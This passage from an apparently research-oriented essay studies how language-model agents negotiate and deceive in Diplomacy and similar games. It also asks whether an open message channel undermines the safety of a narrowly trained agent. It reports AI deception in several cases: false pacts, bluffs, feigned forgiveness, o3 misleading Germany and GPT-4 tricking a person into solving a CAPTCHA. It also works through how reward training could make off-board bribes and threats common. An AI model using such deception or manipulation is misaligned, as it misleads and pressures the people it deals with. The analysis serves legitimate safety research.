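But Claude's peacefulness in these games may not carry over to other games. King's College London's *Shall we play a game?* describes simulated nuclear crises between three leading models. When the stakes were low, Claude almost always did what it had signalled, which built trust. As the conflict grew more serious, its actions consistently went beyond its stated intentions, though only in scenarios without a deadline. The contrast might be due to a different version of Claude or a different game. Either way, a model that does what it says early in a game may not do so later.

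### Training on the results

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on thousands of full-press games in the harness. The same model wrote messages, kept a diary and gave orders, and the reward for the game shaped all three. The model could therefore learn from the effects of its messages, which CICERO's language model never did.

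The model gained one point for each centre it took, lost one for each centre it lost, and received a further 0.2 points for every centre above its starting number. It also received 0.02 points for each message it sent before a movement turn, so 50 messages earned as many points as capturing a centre. The reward did not depend on whether the messages were true, and the researchers did not penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

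To see how the model's writing changed during training, Yan and colleagues gave another model pairs of extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. They did this with and without a hint about what might have changed. Hints about self-correction, asking questions to gather intelligence and adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles significantly improved its accuracy. A hint about "proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression" against the same powers did not. The test gives no good evidence that training the model to gain supply centres made false pacts more common, but it cannot rule this out because it used only 50 pairs of short extracts.

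### Comparisons with people

Li and colleagues compared the negotiating styles of people and models directly. They took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had a model write the next reply in place of one player. Another model then checked each reply for the eight tactics that they had already studied in human play, such as building rapport and apologising. Dividing by the number of sentences gave an average rate for each tactic. If **m** is the list of eight rates for a model and **h** the list for people, one measure of how differently they negotiate is the distance

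‖**m** − **h**‖ = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₈ − *h*₈)²].

Of the three models, Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. A smaller model specialised in mathematics and coding differed most from them, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. None of the three matched people well in offering reassurance or personal thoughts.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender had gained centres. This brought the models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies closer to the human pattern, but they still had difficulty with reassurance and personal thoughts. The models replied to old messages and never played against the people who had written them, so the results do not show whether a more human style wins more games or persuades other players.

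The evidence from live games against people comes from a simplified version of Risk rather than Diplomacy. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the game for *Cooperate to Compete*. Its four players hold private, non-binding talks, and each has a secret objective. Forty people took part in 82 games, with one person facing three models in each game. The people won 41.5 percent of their games, while an assortment of models won 22.0 percent from the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent, about the same as the people.

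People bargained harder than the models, accepting 56.3 percent of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 79.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People promised to send troops to help an opponent in about one of every 16 deals, while the assorted models did so in more than one of every three. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the assorted models 70.2 percent, a difference that could be chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7 percent, was clearly more reliable than people. These results only partly support the claim in the paper's summary that people are "significantly less reliable partners" than models.

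In this game, models' win rate fell from 22.2 percent to 12.3 percent when they could not negotiate. CICERO, by contrast, seems to have won mainly through its orders rather than negotiation. O'Neill and colleagues deliberately made their game tactically simple to highlight the effect of negotiation, so their result does not show that negotiation matters as much in Diplomacy.

Each model wrote a private rationale for its actions, which let the researchers estimate how often it tried to deceive. They found deceptive messages in 20.2 percent of negotiations for the assorted models and 31.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet Gemini also kept more of its agreements. A player can deceive and still keep an agreement by hiding its objective or its reasons for wanting the deal, so counting broken promises would miss this kind of deception. The study has no deception rate for people because they did not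 write rationales.

### What the prompts asked for

A model that lies after being told to lie shows obedience as well as a capacity for deception. Reports about language models in games often blur this distinction. Duffy wrote in his June 2025 article that R1 had decided "unprompted" to be aggressive when it told an opponent, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Perhaps nobody asked for that specific threat, but the standard prompt that Duffy and colleagues published two months later told each model to "achieve world domination" and "expand aggressively". If the public games used similar wording, R1's threat was consistent with its instructions.

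Duffy and colleagues describe their benchmark prompts as minimal, to avoid biasing the models. But through the harness, they told the models to dominate the world and regularly asked them whether they intended to keep their agreements. The question presents breaking an agreement as an option, though it doesn't instruct a model to do so.

| Study | What the prompt asked for | What the models did |
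|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | To consider whether deceiving the other player was necessary | Guided to deceive enemies; no separate rate |
| Duffy and colleagues, persuasion test | To lie | Won over Mistral-Small in 11% of attempts |
| Duffy and colleagues, promise test | To expand aggressively and state whether they would keep agreements | Broke 35% to 51% of promises |
| O'Neill and colleagues, ordinary prompt | To use non-binding talks to strengthen their position | Deceived in about 20% of negotiations |
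| O'Neill and colleagues, deception prompt | To deceive when necessary | Deceived in 83% of negotiations |

O'Neill and colleagues compared two prompts and found that an instruction to deceive when necessary raised the share of negotiations involving deception from 21.1 to 83.0 percent and the win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. The instruction was therefore responsible for most of the deception in the second set of games, though the models also deceived without it. The ordinary prompt was not neutral either, since it called the tool for starting a conversation "Collude".

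*Age of LLM* (2026) comes closer to a test without suggestions. Its prompt gave models little more than the rules of a two-player war game in which each side saw only part of the map. In the final stages, 28 percent of messages from the losing side contained threats the sender could not carry out. Talk should have no value between two players with exactly opposed interests, but the models still bluffed, perhaps because people do in similar situations.

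The models also announced building a missile silo only 14 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for building tanks and 22 percent for attacks. This looks like concealment, though *Age of LLM* acknowledges that the models may have forgotten to mention the silo or had more pressing things to discuss. Bluffing is better evidence that models deceive without being instructed to, since a model has to make up a threat.

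Comparing models under the same prompt can also help. If o3 schemed and Claude refused to betray anyone when given the same instructions, the prompt alone can't explain the difference, and their training presumably does. This still wouldn't mean that o3 schemes when nobody has asked it to win a game.

### Diaries as evidence of a plan

People still disagree about CICERO's offer to defend England in the North Sea, partly because the plan behind the offer is not public. General-purpose models can leave more evidence because researchers can have them write down their reasoning before each message and keep a diary from turn to turn.

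Suppose a model playing Italy writes in its diary in spring, "Take Trieste in the autumn, once Austria has sent its army east." In autumn it writes, "Tell Austria the border is safe, so that the army leaves." It then gives Austria this assurance and attacks Trieste. The first entry shows that the plan came before the assurance, and the second shows that Italy gave the assurance to carry out the plan. Messages and orders alone could not show all of this.

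The harness includes recent diary entries in later prompts, so an entry can carry a plan from one turn to the next. A model might not use the entry, or might work out the same plan again from the board, but the entry is still part of its input when it acts. This makes the entry better evidence than an explanation the model generates afterwards, which may describe a choice it never made.

The order of events matters, however, and the best-known examples don't establish that the plan to deceive came first. Firstpost reports that o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". This is close to a confession, but o3 may have written it after sending the misleading messages, so it doesn't prove that o3 planned the deception beforehand. The same problem affects Kimi-K2's invasion of Italy. The diary entry that Duffy and colleagues quote discusses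 attacking Rome from Tuscany, where France already had an army. Kimi-K2 therefore wrote the entry after Italy had made way for that army, and may not have thought of the attack until then.

A game that O'Neill and colleagues describe is more convincing, because they publish summaries of the private rationales alongside the messages. The player called Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue early on and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and rebuilt the alliance to use Blue's support, then turned on Blue and won on turn 17. The rationale for the false forgiveness explains its purpose at the time, but does not show that Yellow had already planned the final betrayal ten turns earlier.

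Written reasoning can also make a model seem more treacherous than it is. A model playing an ambitious great power may write villainous diary entries because they suit the character, just as R1 wrote theatrical threats. A diary entry planning a betrayal is stronger evidence of intent if the model's orders then carry it out.

A diary with no treacherous thoughts in it proves much less. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which studied private reasoning in a repeated game of attack and restraint, treats access to that reasoning as a key advantage of experimenting with language models. But a model may act on a plan it never wrote down, and a Diplomacy player trained to keep treacherous thoughts out of its diary might go on betraying people without writing about it.

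Researchers could test whether a recorded plan led to a false promise. The harness can replay a single turn up to 120 times, so they could replay the turn in which Italy reassures Austria, both with and without the spring entry about Trieste. If Italy gave the assurance much less often without the entry, the written plan was helping to produce it. If nothing changed, Italy might be working out the same plan again each time, or it might reassure its neighbours regardless of its plans.

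## Does an open message channel undo the safety of a narrow agent?

In May 2024, when the general press reported the accusations in *AI Deception*, Meta responded by emphasizing CICERO's narrow purpose. In a statement to Agence France-Presse, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), Meta did not dispute that CICERO had deceived people. It called CICERO "purely a research project", said its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

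CICERO was trained on one game, but its effects may not have been limited to that game because it also wrote to people. The remark about training sounds reassuring because people expect a program that only plays a board game to do no damage beyond the board, and that is close to true for a chess program.

### Three ways of being narrow

An agent has a narrow goal if everything it tries to achieve lies within one task, narrow knowledge if it knows about little outside it, and narrow actions if its outputs can change nothing outside it. Older game programs were narrow in all three ways, so there was little need to distinguish them.

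| Agent | Goal | Knowledge | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: win the game | Narrow: chess positions | Narrow: legal moves |
| Kramár and colleagues' contract agents | Narrow: win at Diplomacy | Narrow: positions and orders | Narrow: orders, and contracts about orders |
| CICERO | Narrow: a high score for its planner | Mixed: Diplomacy and general English | Narrow for orders, broad for messages |
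| General language model playing Diplomacy | Set by the prompt, usually to win | Broad | Narrow for orders, broad for messages |

The contract agents show that an agent can negotiate, and even break agreements, while remaining narrow in all three ways. CICERO is harder to classify because it combined a planner that had a goal but couldn't produce text with a language model that had learned only to produce likely text.

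Meta's statement is also slightly imprecise about CICERO's knowledge. According to Meta (2022), the language model started from one already trained on internet text, and it had enough information about ordinary life to invent a phone call with a girlfriend. The larger problem is that the statement describes how CICERO learned, which does not determine what its messages could do.

### The argument from open channels

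The case against relying on a narrow domain has five steps:

1. An agent that can send people any text can affect whatever text can bring those people to do.
2. People who play Diplomacy can act outside the game.
3. The rules of the game therefore do not limit the agent's effects.
4. Anyone who calls an agent safe because its domain is narrow needs such a limit.
5. If the agent is safe, something other than its narrow domain must make it safe.

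This argument began in research on systems that can only talk. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines "Oracle AI", an imagined system of at least human intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its operators keep it on one computer, and they can reset it and can give it background information that it cannot alter. The paper concludes that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

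Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, apply the same concern to much weaker systems. They use "language agent" for a machine-learning system whose only output is text. They accept that this restriction makes it harder for an agent to take control of its surroundings, and arguably makes it safer than a system that takes physical actions. But they argue that it could still do serious harm by manipulating people, for example by persuading its supervisor to connect it to the internet or to machinery.

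CICERO was much less intelligent than an Oracle, but in some ways it had more freedom to communicate. It started conversations with strangers who thought it was a person, while an Oracle answers users who know what it is.

### Readers and what they can do

The first two steps depend on who reads the messages. If *D* is the set of things an agent can change directly, and *R* is its full reach, then

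*R*(agent) ⊆ *D*(agent) ∪ *R*(reader 1) ∪ … ∪ *R*(reader *n*).

An agent that can send messages can affect at most what it can change itself and what its readers can change. If seven programs can only submit orders and write to each other, they can affect only the game, however freely they talk. Most of Duffy and colleagues' experiments were close to this. Every's public games were different because people watched them on Twitch. Restricting the readers is therefore one way to limit the effects of an open channel without restricting its language.

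With human readers, the formula's upper limit is almost anything a person can do. CICERO changed people's orders in about one in nine attempts, and those orders concerned imaginary armies. It would presumably have had less success asking for money. This is a good reason to expect little damage from CICERO, but it doesn't refute the first step, because CICERO was limited by its own skill and a more persuasive program could do more.

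One could also reply to the second step that players in the league had few ways to help or harm each other outside the game. They couldn't see each other's usernames, and according to Brown and colleagues, CICERO's connection to the site removed personal information from messages during play. CICERO also had no money for a bribe and no way to carry out a threat.

However, an offer or a threat can work without being genuine. If CICERO had written "Let me have Belgium and I'll send you fifty euros after the game", the offer could have worked as long as the recipient believed it. Anonymity makes such an offer hard to believe, and CICERO's filters for links and email addresses would have made payment harder to arrange. But Brown and colleagues added those filters to protect privacy, in case the language model produced personal details. The filters were part of a miscellaneous group that caught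 14 of 1,330 raw messages, and they would not have blocked an offer to discuss payment through the site after the game.

WebDiplomacy's rules forbid alliances made for reasons outside a game, such as friendship or a favour in another game. Germany's offer to read Italy's thesis in exchange for an attack would break this rule. The rule is necessary only because people can make such deals, so it supports the second step.

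Also, a rule for human players restrains a program only if its designers build the rule in or its operators enforce it. A human player can understand the rule, agree that it is fair and worry about losing an account. CICERO's planner estimated its final score from the board, and a ban for cheating would not have changed that estimate.

### "Limited to plans in a board game"

Brown and colleagues reply to the third step that potential manipulation through CICERO's intents was "limited to plans in a board game". An intent could include an Italian attack on Marseilles, but it could not represent a payment or a phone number. The planner could therefore pursue only changes on the board, whatever the language model could write.

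This limit was partly for convenience. During development, Brown and colleagues considered intents that would cover other players' actions or set a message's tone. They noted that these richer intents were harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and could push the language model too far from its training text. A later system with better labels might well use richer intents.

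The intents also limited what CICERO asked for but not how it asked. If the planner chose an Italian attack on Marseilles, the language model could support the request with an argument about France, an appeal to friendship, or an offer of a favor outside the game, such as reading a thesis.

CICERO was also limited by how it valued messages. Brown and colleagues write that its value filter treated messages as affecting outcomes "only through beliefs". The filter predicted the recipient's orders with piKL, so it discounted messages requesting an obviously bad move. A bribe is usually a request for such a move, with a reason from outside the game.

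Suppose giving up Belgium would lower England's expected score by 0.03, and CICERO offers fifty euros for it. The person playing England might accept. But piKL has no term for money, so with λ = 0.01 the 0.03 loss would divide the predicted odds of acceptance by *e*³, or about 20. CICERO would underestimate the bribe's chance of success unless its anchor policy had been trained on human games in which people accepted such offers. CICERO's simplified model of people made it safer in this respect, because it could hardly calculate the benefit of paying or frightening them.

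### Effects on people outside the game

Beyond the board, the league games most clearly affected what people believed about their opponent. Brown and colleagues report that none of CICERO's 82 opponents showed any suspicion in their in-game messages that one player was a program. One person said in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the other players did not follow up.

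Meta did not tell players about the program, partly out of concern that they would treat it differently if they knew. This is a serious reason, because different treatment would spoil a comparison with human players. Meta also wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human. This is a weaker reason, because measuring how well CICERO played did not require that test, which also made players' false belief part of the experiment.

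Meta could have told everyone in the league that some games would include a program, without identifying which ones. But some players would probably have tried to identify the agent, as players did in Meta's earlier no-press experiments. Players in those experiments often failed, but league players might have succeeded more often because they had conversations to examine.

WebDiplomacy's general notice was a poor substitute. It mentioned AI research and said that certain game modes let users play against AI agents, so a reader could reasonably conclude that games in other modes were between people.

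The team asked for consent after the experiment, so players had control over publication but could not decide beforehand whether to talk to a program. Players who had discussed only the game may not have minded much, but anyone who had talked about a difficult week had unknowingly confided in a program and in the people studying it.

Vice reported that the webDiplomacy community was extremely receptive to Meta's researchers, which suggests the research was popular there. But even a welcoming community can't consent on behalf of each player.

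A silent agent can also pass as human, but people don't confide in it or hear its excuses. Brown and colleagues mention several safeguards against misuse of persuasive programs, including laws that require bots to identify themselves as bots in commercial or political settings, such as one California passed in 2018. A Diplomacy league is neither commercial nor political, so such a law would apparently have left Meta to decide whether to disclose that its agent was a bot.

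These effects were small compared with fraud or blackmail, and nothing suggests that CICERO's planner optimized for them. They still support the third step of the argument, because a program playing by the rules of Diplomacy affected what people believed about something outside the game.

### A confined goal or a confined channel

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because an agent can have an open channel and still be safe. A program that emails a written weather forecast to a million people every morning could in principle send them anything. But nobody expects it to persuade them to hand over their savings, because it doesn't choose its words for their effect on what people do.

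A closed channel can also be harmful. Suppose a video site can only show clips from a fixed list that someone has inspected. If it always chooses whatever keeps a person watching, that person may still lose a lot of sleep. On this view, an agent's objective matters more to safety than the range of messages it can send.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most Oracles to have a motive for manipulating their users, and propose two designs to avoid this. The counterfactual Oracle is scored only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its answer. A machine scores it by comparing the answer with what later happens, so the Oracle has nothing to gain by influencing a reader. The low-bandwidth Oracle's output is restricted, for example to a short list of possible answers.

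The first design would not work for a Diplomacy negotiator, because a program that earned points only when nobody read its messages would have no reason to write useful ones. A negotiator succeeds by changing what other people do, so even a goal that concerns only the board gives it a reason to influence them.

Kenton and colleagues describe such secondary objectives as incentives to learn about or influence parts of the world in pursuit of a main goal. In the earlier dispute over Burgundy, where Germany's chance of winning was 20 percent with an Italian attack and 14 percent without one, a good argument raised it to 17.6 percent. If a bribe made the attack 90 percent likely, Germany's chance would be

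0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 14 = 19.4 percent.

An agent that considered only this number would prefer the bribe. The calculation leaves out the money, the broken site rule and anything else that happens to the person playing Italy. An agent whose goal is confined to the board has no reason to cause harm elsewhere for its own sake, but also no reason to avoid it, so its safety depends on whether harmful methods would help it win.

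Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* raises a similar concern about Oracles, asking whether they consider the consequences of their answers and whether they care about those consequences as their users do. CICERO considered only how its messages would affect its score.

A defender of confined goals could add a penalty. If *u*(*m*) is the expected score after sending message *m*, and *x*(*m*) is 1 when the message contains an offer or threat from outside the game and 0 otherwise, the agent could maximise

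*u*(*m*) − *c* × *x*(*m*).

With a large enough *c*, no bribe would be worthwhile. But a detector has to calculate *x*(*m*) by reading the message, and people can phrase a bribe in more ways than anyone could list. An agent that searched hard for useful messages might find offers that the detector missed, so defining the goal this way brings back the original difficulty of checking an open channel.

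The weather program shows that an agent with unlimited reach need not be dangerous, so the fourth step is too strong if it means that such an agent must be. But an agent's narrowness doesn't establish that it is safe once it can write freely to people. Judging its safety also requires knowing how it chooses its messages and how hard it searches for effective ones.

### Which limits would last

CICERO had several limits that did not come from the rules of Diplomacy. We can judge how durable these limits were by imagining CICERO with a much stronger language model and no other changes.

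| Limit | Where it came from | With a stronger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak persuasion | The program's ability, and distrust when people knew about it | Would probably disappear |
| Messages learned only by imitation | The training method | Would remain, but the imitation would be more convincing |
| Intents containing only orders | The planner's design | Would remain |
| Blocked phrases, links and addresses | Filters | Would remain, with the same gaps |
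| No access to conversations from earlier games | The language model's input | Would remain |
| A score based on supply centres | The planner's goal | Would remain, but would not exclude methods from outside the game |
| Anonymous opponents and five-minute negotiations | The league | Would remain if the organisers kept the format |

Imitation is a better safeguard than it may seem. A perfect imitator would bribe or threaten people about as often as the players it learned from, which is presumably rarely. It would be roughly as dangerous as another player in the league, although its owner could run thousands of copies. Its messages would be only as effective as people's own, since it would not have tested which ones worked.

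CICERO's lack of memory between games also matters. Its language model received only the conversations from the current game, so CICERO could not build a friendship over several months or return to someone who had once given in to it. Richelieu did draw on a memory of past games, though its designers used that memory to improve strategy.

Most of these limits would remain with a better language model, but they came from CICERO's design. The general-purpose players that followed did not use intents made only of orders, or a separate model trained only to imitate Diplomacy players. A developer who wanted a simpler or stronger agent could remove several of CICERO's limits at once without changing the game.

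Meta's statement that it had no plans to use the research in its products offers little further protection, because plans can change. The statement also covered only Meta's own use of CICERO, and Meta had already published the code so that other researchers could build on it.

### Four versions of the agent

Two messages make a useful test for any version of the agent. One is a bribe ("Give me Belgium and I'll send you fifty euros"), and the other is a threat ("Give me Belgium or I'll tell the moderators you cheated"). Both seek a gain on the board by offering or threatening something outside the game.

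Kenton and colleagues would count the threat as manipulation, because it pressures a person by attaching a penalty to refusal. A sincere bribe might not fit their definition, since a person can consider it calmly and accept, but it would still take the negotiation outside the game.

| Version | Could it express the bribe or threat? | Would it find it? | Would anything favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
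| CICERO limited to a formal protocol | No, if the protocol has no free text | No | No |
| CICERO as built | Yes, though filters might stop some wordings | Only by chance, through imitation | Hardly, since its planner could not value money |
| CICERO with reinforcement learning on dialogue | Yes | Yes, if it appeared in training and worked | Yes, if training partners gave in |
| General model told to win at any cost | Yes | Yes, by reasoning | Yes, unless other training outweighed the instruction |

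If CICERO negotiated through a formal protocol such as DAIDE, without DAIDE's free-text features, it could threaten worse relations between two powers but couldn't mention euros or moderators. It could offer money through a code, such as three peace proposals in a row, but only if the human opponent already knew the code.

Restricting a system's output to make it safe can also make it much less useful. Arbital's *Oracle* mentions a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It might be possible to build one safely, but the article gives no way to use it to save the world. The loss could be much smaller in Diplomacy. Formal contracts greatly helped Kramár and colleagues' agents, and CICERO seems to have won mainly through its orders. A CICERO limited to DAIDE might therefore play almost as well, though it could no longer serve as an experiment in ordinary conversation.

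As built, CICERO had a language model that could produce either message, but it had no procedure for inventing better forms of pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote an off-board bribe once in every 100,000 candidates. Even if the value filter always kept the bribe among its best five of eight candidates, it would raise the bribe's chance of selection only from one in eight to one in five, a factor of 1.6.

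The bribe would then appear about once in 62,500 messages. CICERO sent 5,277 messages across the league's 40 games, so the chance of at least one bribe would be about 8 percent. The filter's real effect was probably smaller, because CICERO could not estimate what money meant to people.

If CICERO's language model were trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own messages, even a rare bribe could become common. The designers would probably penalise departures from human language, since earlier agents trained by self-play had drifted into private codes. CICERO's formula for choosing orders shows how much the size of this penalty matters.

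Suppose the bribe again starts with a probability of one in 100,000, and adds 0.05 to the expected score compared with any other message. Training to the optimum multiplies its odds by *e* raised to the power 0.05/λ. With λ = 0.01, this factor is about 148, so the model would send the bribe about once in 700 messages. With λ = 0.003, which CICERO used when choosing its own orders, the factor is about 17 million and the model would send the bribe more than 99 percent of the time.

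This assumes that the bribe works on the players used in training. Copies of CICERO gain nothing from fifty euros, and Kenton and colleagues warn that simulated people may have quirks that real people don't share. Meta's imitating agents rewarded players for writing more often, so a program trained against them might learn to send constant friendly messages long before it learned to bribe. General language models might be more responsive. Kimi-K2, for example, gave up its last fleet after o3 promised not to pester it in future games.

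There is evidence that training on results can teach a program to deceive. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2017 negotiating agent, built by Mike Lewis (later a member of the CICERO team) and others, that learned to deceive through self-play without being designed to. It would pretend to want an item it did not value, then give it up as if making a concession. This supports the concern that rewards can produce dishonest bargaining, but the deception stayed within the task, so it doesn't show that rewards would lead a program to use bribes or threats from outside the game.

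A general model told to win by any means doesn't have to discover bribery by trial and error, because its training data already describes it. The model can infer that an opponent is a person, that people want money, and that offering some might help it gain Belgium. Even if it can't pay, a false offer might be enough in a game without checks on what players claim.

*AI Deception* recounts an early example of this kind of reasoning from a test of GPT-4. The model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and tricked a person into solving it by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. *AI Deception* also cites MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which language models tended to use lies and other unethical behaviour to succeed. The CAPTCHA case is closer to an off-board bribe because GPT-4 recruited someone outside its task, while most of the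 behaviour in MACHIAVELLI took place inside the games.

Neither example shows that a current model would blackmail someone to gain a territory in the game. Many developers train their models to refuse fraud and threats, and a model might refuse here too, even if told to win at any cost. The general-purpose Diplomacy players described earlier wrote almost entirely to other models, so their games do not establish whether a model would defraud or threaten a person.

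This version's goal is as narrow as a chess engine's, since it only has to win one game. If it refuses to threaten the person playing England, that must be because its training gave weight to something besides winning. An agent that can write freely to people may therefore be safer with a broader set of aims.
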